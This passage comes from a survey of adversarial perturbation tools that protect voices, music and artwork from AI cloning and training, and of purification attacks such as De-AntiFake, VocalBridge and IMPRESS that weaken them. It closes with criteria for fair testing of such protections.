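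AntiFake's makers also tested what they call adaptive attackers. One applied four standard operations: storing the sound more coarsely, lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, filtering out high and low frequencies, and converting the sound to a spectrogram and back. The operations and their settings came from an earlier paper, so this is a fixed list, as in the early tests of image protections. Filtering weakened AntiFake the most, but it also blurred the speech, and none of the resulting clones passed verification.

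The other attacker was closer to adaptive. It searched for a change that would undo the perturbation, using the verification system's score and human ratings as guides. Three of 100 clips passed verification, each after roughly 8,000 to 9,000 attempts. Neither attacker cleaned the recordings with a generative model, although the tool's makers warned that better purification might one day defeat it.

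### Cleaning speech in two stages

In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility with three protections (AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard) and six cloning systems (YourTTS, SV2TTS, TorToiSe, DiffVC, OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC). Their attacker has only protected recordings and doesn't know which protection the speaker used.

The attack first cleans the recording with a diffusion model, as DiffPure does with pictures. This removes much of the perturbation, but it also muffles the voice and moves the embeddings of different speakers closer together. Voice cloning depends on the detail lost in this step, so the attack uses a second model to restore it.

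To train the second model, the researchers ran unprotected speech through the first stage and taught the model to recover the original from the muffled version. This works on protected speech because, after the first stage, protected and unprotected recordings look much alike to a cloning program. Unlike BridgePure, which needs pairs made with the protection tool, this attack needs only unprotected speech. The second model also receives a rough guide to the sounds being spoken, built from a transcript and the average spectrum of each speech sound. The transcript remains reliable because the perturbation targets the voice and leaves the words intact.

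The researchers used five sentences from each of 25 speakers and kept 739 clones that had passed at least one verification system before protection. The table shows how often two such systems, x-vector and d-vector, accepted the clones. The four operations that AntiFake's makers had used come from WaveGuard, and AudioPure is an existing diffusion purifier.

| Protection | No cleaning | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Two-stage attack |
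|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 16% / 11% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 32% / 22% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 26% / 13% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |

The WaveGuard column shows that WaveGuard's operations hardly help against AntiFake, as its makers had found, though they do weaken the other two protections. It was a mistake to treat these operations as a guide to stronger attacks. AudioPure alone accounted for most of the loss of protection in AttackVC and VoiceGuard, and it was built for recognising spoken commands, not for cloning. AntiFake held up better against AudioPure, but the attack's second stage made a large difference there. The transcript mattered less, since removing it lowered average acceptance across the three protections by only two to three percentage points.

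Even before any cleaning, AntiFake was also weaker against OpenVoice and SeedVC, the two systems it had not been computed against. Verification accepted 33 to 46% of their clones, compared with 6% or less of those from the other four systems. One would expect this from the makers' encoder table, and it is a reason not to rely on ElevenLabs alone.

Fan and colleagues also asked 20 people whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker, collecting 800 judgements. Clones made from cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected ones, and the two-stage attack did better than existing purifiers. The speech used to train and test the attack came from different speakers in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Other kinds of recording, such as a noisy voicemail, might be harder to clean.

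In a last experiment, the researchers recomputed AttackVC's perturbation with full knowledge of the purifier, and the d-vector system still accepted over 80% of the clones. But calculating exactly how the purifier reacts to a perturbation takes too much memory, so they used two approximations. One treats the purifier as if it left the sound unchanged, and the other covers only the first stage. A better calculation might produce a stronger protection, so this result is much less certain than the main one.

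### Tests from 2026

Two later studies support the finding that purification weakens AntiFake. *TTS-Guard* (2026), which introduces a way to prove ownership of a speech model, reports that the De-AntiFake purifier reduced AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%.

In the other study, *VocalBridge*, Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala (2026) present an attack closely related to BridgePure. It learns from pairs of original and protected speech by 57 people, none of them the victims, and works on a compressed representation of the sound. They tested five protections and six cloning systems, and measured what share of the clones rejected by verification were accepted after cleaning. The better of the attack's two versions recovered 29 to 45% of these clones, depending on the protection. Against AntiFake it recovered 32%, compared with 39% for De-AntiFake.

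These figures look far better for the protections than those of Fan and colleagues, but the two measures differ. The recovery rate includes clones that might have failed even without protection, so even a perfect purifier might not reach 100%. The result also depends heavily on the verification system. For example, when AntiFake recordings were cloned with VQMIVC, recovery was 68% measured with x-vector and 6% with d-vector. A study that used only x-vector could have reported that the protection was broken, even though it looks nearly intact under d-vector.

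As with BridgePure's paintings, the attacker may not need pairs from the tool that protected the audio. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues trained a version of their attack on a single protection, GAN-ADV, and used it against the others. Average recovery stayed at about 29% for POP and fell from 26% to 18% for AntiFake.

Some tests favour the protections. *RVCBench* (2026) found that Demucs, an ordinary denoiser, did not restore the quality of clones made from protected speech. *Silence-the-Mimic* (October 2026) reports that verification still rejected over 90% of clones after operations such as frequency filtering. AntiFake was tested against much the same operations three years earlier, and De-AntiFake has since shown that passing such tests predicts little about whether a protection will hold up.

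*MUTE* (2026), from November, protects speech against programs that animate a face to match a voice. Its tests include WavePurifier, a diffusion-based cleaner, and an attacker who knows which frequencies the perturbation occupies and cleans only those. The targeted cleaning made almost no difference, but this is a modest adaptive test, scored automatically. In De-AntiFake's comparison, clones passed verification much more often after the two-stage attack than after cleaning with WavePurifier, so MUTE might do worse against the two-stage attack.

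The strength of the perturbation also matters here. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) adds perturbations to stop attackers from identifying anonymised speakers. Most purifiers distorted the speech so much that they hindered the attacker, but one removed small perturbations almost completely.

Voice researchers have avoided some of the faults of the early image tests. They usually try several cloning systems, and automatic scores mean more for voices than for artists' styles, because attackers sometimes want to fool a verification system. But a phone scam has to fool a person, and there is little evidence from listeners. The main test of whether a clone made from cleaned audio sounds like the victim is De-AntiFake's listening study, which had 20 participants.

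### One cloning attempt or a whole training set

A scammer needs only one convincing clip. They can try several recordings, purifiers and cloning programs, and listen to the results before calling the victim, so even a recovery rate of 30% may be enough. A protection against training, by contrast, has to spoil what a model learns from a whole set of recordings.

*Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) introduced POP, which is of the second kind. It makes speech unlearnable with error-minimising noise, as Huang and colleagues did for pictures. *SafeSpeech* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, presents a defence that also computes its perturbation against a substitute speech model. The researchers say earlier defences are vulnerable to robust training methods, which leave the recordings unchanged.

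*E2E-VGuard* (2025) tested its protection against both fine-tuning and cloning without training. Compared with the best earlier protection, it made clones about 20% harder to understand on average after fine-tuning, and 33 to 50% harder without training. Speaker similarity also fell more without training. Results from cloning without training may therefore overstate how well a protection works against fine-tuning.

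Of the purification studies, De-AntiFake covers only cloning without training, and VocalBridge appears to have tested POP and SafeSpeech the same way, although POP is designed to interfere with training. It is therefore unclear how well these tools would protect recordings that somebody cleans and then uses for fine-tuning.

### HarmonyCloak and music

HarmonyCloak, which its makers presented at a leading security conference in May 2025, is meant to stop models from learning from instrumental music. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), it also uses error-minimising noise. The model predicts each step $x_t$ of a piece from the $p$ steps before it, and the perturbation makes the right answer easy to predict:

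$$\min_\theta \; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1}, \ldots, x_{t-p}+\delta_{t-p}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the true next step. When this probability is close to 1 at every step, the loss is close to zero, so the model should learn little about the structure or style of the music.

HarmonyCloak's makers tested it on three music-generating models and reported that models trained on protected pieces produced much worse music. They also tested whether listeners could hear the perturbation. According to AI Musicpreneur, a blog for musicians, only one of about 50 listeners noticed anything, in two of 15 samples. This supports the claim that the music still sounds right, but doesn't show that the protection works.

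New Atlas, a technology news site, reports two further claims about HarmonyCloak. The first is that it can produce noise that works on many models, including future ones. Nobody can test it on future models in advance, and it faces the same second-mover problem as image protections. The second is that the noise depends on settings specific to each song, so an attacker would have to discover them song by song. That might hinder someone trying to calculate the noise and subtract it, but De-AntiFake and Noisy Upscaling don't need a protection's settings, and BridgePure defeated a service that chose among five protections at random.

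In images, error-minimising noise lost much of its effect on classifiers that started from pretrained weights, and a person who wants to imitate one musician would probably fine-tune an existing model too. Musicians also have a harder time than illustrators keeping unprotected work out of circulation, because their back catalogues are already on streaming services and CDs. An attacker could train on those songs directly or, with access to the protection tool, use them to make pairs of unprotected and protected versions.

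*My Music My Choice* protects vocals in songs against voice cloning and reports an automatic intelligibility score of 0.944 for the protected singing and 0.558 for clones made from it. The score measures how clearly the words come through, so it can't show whether a clone still sounds like the singer.

No one appears to have published a test of HarmonyCloak, or of any other music protection, against an adaptive attacker. The evidence for music protections is therefore about the same as it was for art protections when Glaze came out, with good results from the makers and no outside attempt to break the protection.

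## Can a protection resist an attacker who knows how it works?

Someone who knows how a protection works can look for a cleaning method that removes it. Glaze's makers responded to one such method with version 2.1, after Hönig's team had already found it. A more ambitious remedy is to plan for the cleaning in advance and include a purifier in the calculation that produces the perturbation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta^*;\, x) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, \text{Pure}(x + \delta))$$

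The owner faces the original problem, except that the attacker now runs the protected picture through a purifier, Pure, before training on it. The perturbation still has to spoil the training.

### Calculating through a purifier

To improve a perturbation, a program has to work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the final result. That is easy if the attacker only blurs the picture, which is a single simple operation. It is harder if the attacker uses a diffusion purifier, which runs a large network many times, each time on the previous output, because the program has to trace the effect back through every run. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* rejects the direct calculation as inefficient, partly because the model that the attacker fine-tunes also needs a lot of memory. *Shared Vulnerabilities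 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* lists eleven diffusion purifiers and marks nine as prone to running out of memory during this calculation.

The purifier also adds fresh random noise every time, so a perturbation that survives one run may not survive the next. The usual solution is to average the calculation over several runs, which multiplies the computation required and may still not be enough. In the AntiPure experiments, repeated runs of DiffPure produced cleaned versions that differed from one another far more than the protected picture differed from the original.

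A well-known shortcut is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The program runs the real purifier on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it treats the purifier as if it left the picture unchanged. This is nearly true for mild compression, so the calculation still points in a useful direction. A diffusion purifier noticeably changes even clean pictures, so *Shared Vulnerabilities* rates BPDA as ineffective against such purifiers. The attempt in *De-AntiFake* to strengthen AttackVC relied partly on BPDA.

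An attacker does better by replacing the purifier with a shorter one. *Shared Vulnerabilities* attacks image classifiers by computing the perturbation through a purifier with three denoising steps, averaged over five runs. It then tests the same perturbed pictures, unchanged, on eight other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and DiffPure. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the classifier mislabelled 80.4% of the purified pictures on average.

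To explain this, the researchers added faint random noise to pictures and mapped which parts of each purifier's output still depended on it, and the maps overlapped. Stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive places, but those places tended to be sensitive in other purifiers too. A perturbation computed through a strong purifier ends up in those places, so few purifiers can remove it. Perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. Other kinds of defence don't necessarily fail together to the same degree. Among adversarially trained classifiers, a perturbation computed against one fooled another only 5.8% of the time.

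Shared weaknesses in purifiers help people who design protections, because the owner wouldn't have to guess exactly which purifier a copyist will use. But in the study, the researchers needed only a single wrong answer from a classifier they had access to. A protection has to spoil a whole training run on a model that adapts to the pictures, which the study didn't test.

### Attempts with the purifier in the loop

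AntiPure attacks the purifier so that the cleaning itself damages the picture, rather than trying to make the original perturbation survive purification. This is harder than attacking Stable Diffusion. The purifiers studied work directly on pixels and have no encoder to exploit. Their weights also stay fixed, whereas a model being fine-tuned gradually learns the flaws in its training pictures. Since purification starts from a picture whose composition is already in place, the perturbation can affect only fine detail.

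AntiPure therefore disturbs the fine detail in each small patch and makes the purifier less responsive to how far the denoising has progressed. Its developers call it a "simple diagnostic" and consider structural distortion like Anti-DreamBooth's out of reach. They hope to make copying harder and the resulting fakes easier to recognise, a much more modest aim than preventing imitation.

Pleimling and colleagues report two attempts to defend pictures against their own attack. The first used UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces. They computed new perturbations for 17 photographs whose protection they had already defeated, cleaning each picture with SDXL after every step of the calculation. The new protection survived the attack in only three of the 17.

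The team found that the quantity UnGANable tries to increase stopped improving after four steps. A likely reason is that SDXL kept undoing the previous step's progress. As the team describes it, the procedure cleans the picture between steps but doesn't calculate how a change to the picture would affect SDXL's output. A designer who did that calculation might get further. Since UnGANable guards against editing, the result is only weak evidence about protections against training.

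The other attempt used SIREN, the hidden mark that reveals unauthorised fine-tuning. The team retrained SIREN with FLUX cleaning the pictures during training. A detector had found the ordinary mark in 99.1% of samples of generated pictures, but it found the new one in none. SIREN's training error rose and fluctuated instead of falling, which suggests that the new mark never formed, rather than that the attack defeated it. The detector might also have missed a different kind of mark, because the team had trained it on the ordinary one.

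These were early attempts at a difficult calculation, and their failure doesn't rule out better ones. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* also simulated a purifier, and its protection partly withstood JPEG compression but not Noisy Upscaling or FLUX. The designer also has to guess which model the attacker will use after the cleaning, since Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker can switch to a different one.

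### VOID and the randomness of the code

*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026, USENIX Security) argues that older protections fail because they try to push the picture's encoding towards something false, and the model removes that push as noise. VOID instead tries to make the encoding itself random.

It can do this because the encoder in Stable Diffusion doesn't give a picture one fixed code. For every entry it produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the program draws the code at random:

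$$z = \mu + \sigma n$$

The spread is normally tiny, so the draw makes little difference. VOID looks for a perturbation that makes the spread large:

$$\max_\delta \; \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i(x+\delta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\text{sd}\big(n_\theta(z_t,t,c) - n_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)\big]$$

The second term deals with the prompt. To make a picture match a caption, the program compares the denoiser's predictions with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference. VOID reduces the standard deviation of that difference across its entries, so that it carries less information about what to draw. The owner can't know the copyist's prompt, so VOID uses an automatically generated caption. VOID also confines the perturbation to the half of the picture where people are least likely to notice it.

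Qiu and colleagues measured five encoders and found that the spread was on average about eight times as sensitive to changes in the picture as the mean. They conclude that the encoder weakens perturbations aimed at the mean. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Xue's finding that a perturbation can move the code ten times as far as it moves the pixels, though the two teams measured the effect differently. VOID's argument depends only on the comparison between spread and mean.

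The team compared VOID with 24 other protections at a budget of 8/255, across five collections of faces, objects and paintings. They scored each one by FID, so a higher score means the copyist's pictures are further from what they should be. VOID averaged 365 across three ways of fine-tuning and three of editing, while the best older protection averaged 113. Many of the pictures made from VOID-protected images were pure noise.

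VOID's advantage was smaller with DreamBooth, which most of the studies of art protections used. On a collection of objects, VOID scored 222 and ACE, a strong older protection, scored 88. But the likeness between the generated and expected pictures was only slightly lower with VOID (0.69) than with ACE (0.74), and the pictures matched their prompts almost equally well. Qiu and colleagues also left the lowest noise levels out of the fine-tuning tests to make them harder for the protections, because heavy noise drowns out most perturbations. This choice may have exaggerated VOID's lead over tools that work best at low noise.

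### What VOID has and hasn't faced

Qiu and colleagues then tested VOID against several countermeasures, again on objects. The table shows FID after fine-tuning all the model's weights.

| Countermeasure | VOID | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 416.5 | 219.7 |
| Added noise | 313.1 | 209.7 |
| Blurring | 244.9 | 73.3 |
| JPEG compression | 275.5 | 134.5 |
| IMPRESS++ | 295.5 | 153.0 |
| Upscaling | 304.4 | 192.3 |
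| Liu and colleagues' attack | 163.3 | 88.0 |

The attack by Liu's team, which combines cleaning with changed captions, did the most damage. VOID held up better than ACE throughout, but the comparison has two problems. The table has no scores for unprotected pictures after the same treatment, so some of the remaining FID may come from the blurring or the upscaling. Also, for all six combinations of an older protection and a copying method, the score with added noise is exactly 10.00 below the score without it. Real measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so somebody should rerun the comparison before relying on it.

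The team also built an attack specifically against VOID. It retrains the encoder, the decoder and the denoiser together until an edit of the protected picture reproduces that picture. One version adds a penalty that pulls the spread back to normal. The retraining made little progress for more than 70 steps. It eventually lowered FID to 219 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 176 on version 2.1, but the pictures remained badly blurred. Qiu and colleagues stress that the attack needed about 79 gigabytes of memory and roughly two hours on a data-centre graphics card. A copyist can rent such a card, so the blurred output is better evidence for VOID than the hardware and time required.

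In a simpler attack, the copyist skips the random draw and uses the mean as the code. This should remove most of the harm if the harm comes mainly from the draw's large spread. It might not defeat VOID completely, since the perturbation may also shift the mean, but it takes no extra work and the published tests don't include it.

Qiu and colleagues also didn't test DiffPure, LightShed or BridgePure. VOID disrupts purifiers that use a latent diffusion model. With two of them, a classifier's accuracy fell from about 78% on clean pictures to almost zero once the team applied VOID's method. But the original DiffPure works on pixels, and LightShed and BridgePure learn from pairs of original and protected pictures, so none of them has to go through the encoder that VOID exploits. Making the pairs would be easy because VOID's code is public, so a provider couldn't use ownership checks to control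 who runs it.

The protection also worked on two FLUX editors, though less strongly. FID was 105 on one and 87 on the other, and the edits showed distorted shapes and colours instead of noise. All of VOID's scores were computed automatically, with no ratings from artists or other people. The team writes that the protection "is not absolute" and that future adaptive attacks may weaken it.

### A proof about unlearnable examples

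Tests can cover only the attacks that somebody thought of, so some researchers look for a mathematical guarantee. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, base theirs on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_c \, p(c \mid x)\,\big]$$

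Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that a picture $x$ belongs to category $c$. If every picture clearly belongs to one category, the Bayes error is zero. If half of the pictures that look a certain way are cats and half are dogs, even the best possible classifier will be wrong about them half the time.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so the method estimates them for each picture from the labels of the other pictures, giving similar pictures more weight. It then changes each picture, within the budget, to raise the estimated error, which generally moves the picture towards those from other categories. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

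The central theorem is that this procedure never lowers the estimated Bayes error if the similarity measure is smooth and each step is small enough. A corollary extends this to collections in which some pictures must stay unchanged. Neither result guarantees that the error will rise at all. The proof also treats the whole objective as smooth, but the objective contains a maximum over categories and has a kink wherever two categories tie.

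Another theorem guarantees that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of pictures grows, but the number required increases exponentially with the number of features that describe a picture. The network used here has hundreds of features, so no real collection would be large enough for the theorem to guarantee a close estimate.

The more important gap is that the theorem concerns how well a classifier could label the perturbed pictures, whereas the owner wants a model trained on them to fail on normal ones. Pictures can be hard to label correctly and still train a model that works on normal ones. For example, if somebody randomly changed a quarter of the labels in a collection, the Bayes error would rise steeply, because nobody can predict random mistakes, yet a model could still learn what a cat looks like from the correct majority.

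A classifier trained only on the perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures had 28.1% accuracy on normal ones, compared with 95.1% after training on the originals. A Bayes error of about 25% can't by itself explain such a large drop, so the protection evidently also depends on how the classifier learns. This is consistent with the much higher accuracy that adversarial training achieved on the same pictures.

The guarantee covers only the images the owner publishes, so it doesn't apply when an attacker purifies them and trains on the altered versions. Zhang and colleagues don't test the protection against purification. They study only classifiers and leave generative models to future work.

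The method does best when clean data is added. The team trained classifiers on an unprotected half of CIFAR-10, either alone or with a protected version of the other half.

| Training data | Accuracy on normal pictures |
|---|---|
| Clean half only | 91.2% |
| Clean half plus Huang and colleagues' unlearnable examples | 92.5% |
| Clean half plus the new unlearnable examples | 69.7% |

Huang's examples slightly helped the classifier, while the new ones seriously harmed it. A company that unknowingly mixed the new examples into its training data would end up with a worse model. But a trainer who can tell which pictures are clean can simply discard the rest and get 91.2% accuracy. As with Nightshade, the owner's pictures would then at least stay out of the model.

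### When the model's provider takes part

All of these methods leave the attacker in control of the model. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) examine how the company that releases the model could help. The owner still runs a tool such as Mist, but the company trains the model to react to Mist's perturbation as a trigger.

The provider retrains the autoencoder's encoder and part of its decoder so that a picture protected with Mist decodes to a high-contrast pattern, while an unprotected picture decodes much as before. Because the model is now trained to respond to the perturbation, the perturbation can be very faint. Kang and colleagues used a budget of 2/255, compared with 17/255 in the original Mist.

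Anyone who downloads the model can try to undo this. The attacker runs Mist on some unprotected pictures and fine-tunes the encoder until the protected versions decode to the clean ones. Kang and colleagues call this *re-alignment*. They used 73 Monet paintings that the provider had not trained on.

To make the model resist re-alignment, the provider simulates a few steps of the attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that the protection survives them. A real attack runs for many more steps, so the long version of this training first simulates a whole epoch, one pass through the training pictures, and then starts the few-step simulation from the resulting model.

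The team tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by editing protected and clean versions of 100 paintings and measuring how different the results looked. Protection counts as removed when the difference is no larger than with the original model. Fidelity measures how closely the new autoencoder's output matches the original's on unprotected pictures, and higher is better.

| Model | Difference before attack | Difference after 20 epochs | Epochs until removal | Fidelity |
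|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.225 | – | – | – |
| Trained to react to Mist | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 | 30.9 dB |
| With short rehearsal | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 | 29.8 dB |
| With long rehearsal | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 | 25.7 dB |

With the long rehearsal, the protection lasted through all 20 epochs of fine-tuning instead of being removed after one. A second run of the same training gave weaker protection, at 0.495 after 20 epochs, but still well above the original model after 50.

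Twenty epochs over 73 paintings is 1,460 single-picture passes, which is little work for a graphics card. The attacker also used only one learning rate, changed only the encoder and didn't adapt the attack to the rehearsal. The score rises whenever the two edits differ, so a high score could mean either that the model is producing the intended pattern or that it has broken down. After 20 epochs the edits had begun to turn into shapeless texture. That still stops the copyist from using this model, but Kang and colleagues describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

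The long rehearsal that produced this delay made the autoencoder less accurate on ordinary pictures for everyone who uses the model, including people who never asked for protection. A provider that competes on image quality would have little reason to accept this unless a law or a large customer required it. The tests also cover only editing with a single protection tool, and don't include an attacker who purifies the picture first. Purification could be a serious problem, because removing a perturbation as faint as 2/255 would remove the trigger.

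The scheme assumes that the attacker can't get an unmodified autoencoder, because putting the original back would undo the protection without any training. That assumption is already false for Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose original weights are public. A provider could meet it only with a new model that it never releases without the modified autoencoder. Even then, a copyist could use a model from a company that doesn't take part. That model wasn't trained to react to the trigger, so the owner would have only the protection that the faint perturbation provides by itself. An owner who lowered the perturbation budget because one provider cooperates would therefore be less protected against all the others.

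## What would a fair test of a protection look like?

A poor test can make either a protection or an attack look stronger than it is. Weak imitators and outdated cleaning tools had this effect in tests of Glaze and Mist. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) calls a common weakness of protections "path dependence". A protection with this weakness blocks one route to a usable copy but fails when the attacker takes another, such as processing the pictures first. Testers therefore have to try several routes and report which ones they tried.

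### Describing the attacker in advance

Testers should write down the threat model before they see any results, because otherwise they can exclude any attack that defeated the protection. For style mimicry, the attacker might want saleable pictures in one illustrator's style and have 20 protected works and five old unprotected ones. This attacker can run the protection tool and will work for a weekend with one gaming graphics card.

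Some common assumptions favour the protection. *PersGuard* (2025), which proposes building protection into the model rather than perturbing pictures, objects that perturbation tools rely on the ideal case where every training picture is protected. Hönig and colleagues also assumed this, but they were trying to break the tools, and an attack that works on a fully protected portfolio should work at least as well on a partly protected one. When a tool's makers assume it, their tests miss a likely cause of failure.

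*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies similar reasoning in AntiDB_Purify, a framework for testing face protections. The framework gives each protection the attacker's exact base model and training prompt, which a real owner wouldn't know. If cleaning defeats a protection under these conditions, it should also defeat the weaker version an owner could compute in practice.

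### Several training methods and current models

If a test uses only one training script, a protection can look strong just because the script is weak, as happened with Glaze. The choice of base model matters just as much. Chen's team fine-tuned only Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, also relied mainly on that model, but they repeated parts of their study with version 1.5, SDXL and a different fine-tuning method. They leave open whether their findings hold for newer generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, whose denoisers have a different design.

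A copyist in late 2026 can choose one of those newer models, so a fair test should include at least one of them. It should also include at least one model whose encoder differs from the encoder the protection was made for. If the protection's makers can recompute the perturbation for the new model, testers should try both the old and the recomputed versions, as Zhao and colleagues did with one newer image editor. Testing the old version shows what happens to pictures already online, and testing the recomputed one shows whether the method still works for new pictures.

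### Resizing, filters and purpose-built attacks

Even when nobody is attacking a protection, a website may resize a picture and a messaging app may then compress it. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, April 2026) tested resizing and JPEG compression, separately and together, on 100 photographs of faces. It compared edits of protected photographs with edits of unprotected ones, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical.

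DF-RAP, one of the protections, was designed to survive compression by social networks and held up relatively well against compression alone. But when the researchers compressed the photographs and then halved their size, the similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.88, so the edits came out much as they would have without protection, which a test of compression alone would not have shown.

The results for other protections were more mixed than the team's conclusions suggest. FaceLock's similarity rose only from 0.52 to 0.60, so by this measure most of its effect survived. FaceShield's similarity was 0.87 before any processing, so it had little effect to begin with. The study covers editing and videos of talking faces, so its figures don't apply to training. Its main lesson is still relevant, however, because protections against training should also be tested against ordinary operations in the sequences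 in which they really occur.

The next step is to try cleaning software that anyone can download. AntiDB_Purify includes two diffusion purifiers, DiffPure and its variant GrIDPure, which works on small overlapping patches. It also includes two simple filters that use no machine learning and smooth a picture while keeping its edges. Chen's team applied these tools to pictures protected by four methods, then fine-tuned a model on the cleaned pictures. Each cell in the table gives the share of generated pictures with no detectable face, followed by how closely the faces in the rest resemble the real person.

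| Training photographs | Prompt: "a photo" of the person | Prompt: "a dslr portrait" of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 3% / 0.69 | 13% / 0.44 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 27% / 0.40 | 90% / 0.19 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, filtered | 0% / 0.55 | 30% / 0.31 |
| SimAC | 3% / 0.50 | 100% / – |
| SimAC, filtered | 0% / 0.71 | 13% / 0.45 |
| DisDiff | 7% / 0.57 | 87% / 0.21 |
| DisDiff, filtered | 3% / 0.70 | 17% / 0.47 |
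| HF-ADB | 0% / 0.65 | 13% / 0.45 |
| HF-ADB, filtered | 0% / 0.65 | 10% / 0.43 |

Simple filters undid SimAC and DisDiff almost completely. Anti-DreamBooth kept some of its effect against them, although DiffPure raised the likeness further, to 0.61 and 0.50. Chen's team noticed that HF-ADB's perturbation, which is placed in the finest detail, tended to survive cleaning, but it had barely protected the photographs to begin with. A perturbation that is hard to remove is useless unless it also stops the model from learning, so testers should first check that the protection works without an attack.

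A test of SimAC could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the prompt. Every picture generated with one prompt lacked a face, while nearly all of those generated with another had one. These figures come from 30 pictures per prompt for a single person, though the team says its findings held for other people.

A protection that survives ready-made tools should then face an adaptive attack designed for it. If the attack succeeds, the protection should be revised to resist it and tested again. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this with Glaze in *IMPRESS*. Their attack exploits the change in a protected picture after encoding and decoding, so they added a term to Glaze's calculation that penalises this change. The added term made little difference to the attack, and with a very large penalty, the protection nearly stopped working even without an attack. However, people who have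 just published an attack have little reason to look hard for a good revision, so the protection's makers should get the chance as well.

### Results for different numbers of leaked pairs

A protection can look sound or useless depending on the number of leaked pairs, so testers should plot the success of the imitations against that number, starting from zero. A horizontal line should mark the result for unprotected art.

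The graph needs a second curve for an attacker who trains only on the leaked originals. The BridgePure test on paintings lacks this comparison. If both attackers do equally well, the test shows only that the originals had leaked.

The pairs should also come from a separate run of the tool. Given the BridgePure result with Monet's paintings, testers should try pairs from unrelated artists too.

### Unprotected art as the baseline

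A bad imitation proves little unless the same model can make a good one from unprotected art. Kang and colleagues build this comparison into their score:

$$s = \frac{S_o - S_p}{S_o - S_b}$$

Each $S$ measures how closely generated pictures match the style of the original artwork. $S_o$ is the measurement after training on the unprotected original, $S_p$ after training on the protected version, and $S_b$ for the base model with no fine-tuning. A score of 0 means the protection did nothing, and 1 means the copyist learned nothing useful about the style. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. The denominator is the amount of style the copyist could have learned, so an artwork doesn't look well protected just because the model imitates it poorly.

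A fair test needs an accurate baseline for unprotected images. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compares eight protections on photographs of 50 people and works by 50 artists. For unprotected photographs, it reports an FID of 200 in its main results but 283 in its breakdown by perturbation budget. With AdvDM at a budget of 4/255, FID was 270. A higher FID means stronger protection, so AdvDM had a clear effect compared with the baseline of 200 but none compared with the baseline of 283.

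A test of a cleaning attack needs a baseline of unprotected photographs cleaned in the same way. When Chen's team cleaned Anti-DreamBooth photographs with DiffPure, 30% of the generated portraits had no detectable face, compared with 13% for unprotected photographs that had not been cleaned. The gap could be due to surviving protection, damage from DiffPure, or chance. Running DiffPure on the unprotected photographs too would help distinguish these explanations and show how much quality the copyist loses through the attack.

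The results should also include the time, hardware and manual work the copyist needs. In Chen's tests, DiffPure took about four seconds per picture and 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. Hönig's team chose the strength of several attacks by hand, and a report should include the failed attempts at such tuning as well as the final run.

Testers who compare several protections also have to consider how visibly each one alters the artist's picture, because a protection may win simply by changing the picture more. An equal perturbation budget doesn't guarantee equal visibility. At a budget of 16/255, the visible difference in Ye's tests ranged from 0.39 for SimAC to 0.46 for Anti-DreamBooth. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* addresses this by also scoring a weakened version of its new protection that is no more visible than its rivals.

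### The dispute over IMPRESS

Testers also have to decide how to score an imitation, and the argument over IMPRESS shows how much that choice matters. Cao and colleagues used artists from WikiArt, a collection of mostly historical art, and reimplemented Glaze from its makers' paper. They fine-tuned a model on 24 works per artist. Two automatic classifiers sorted the imitations into about 40 genres, and an imitation counted as successful if the artist's genre was among the top three predictions.

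| Training pictures | Right genre, CLIP | Right genre, diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Protected with Glaze | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Protected, then cleaned with IMPRESS | 87.0% | 82.3% |

By the CLIP score, cleaning recovered 92% of what Glaze had taken away. The second classifier gave a similar result.

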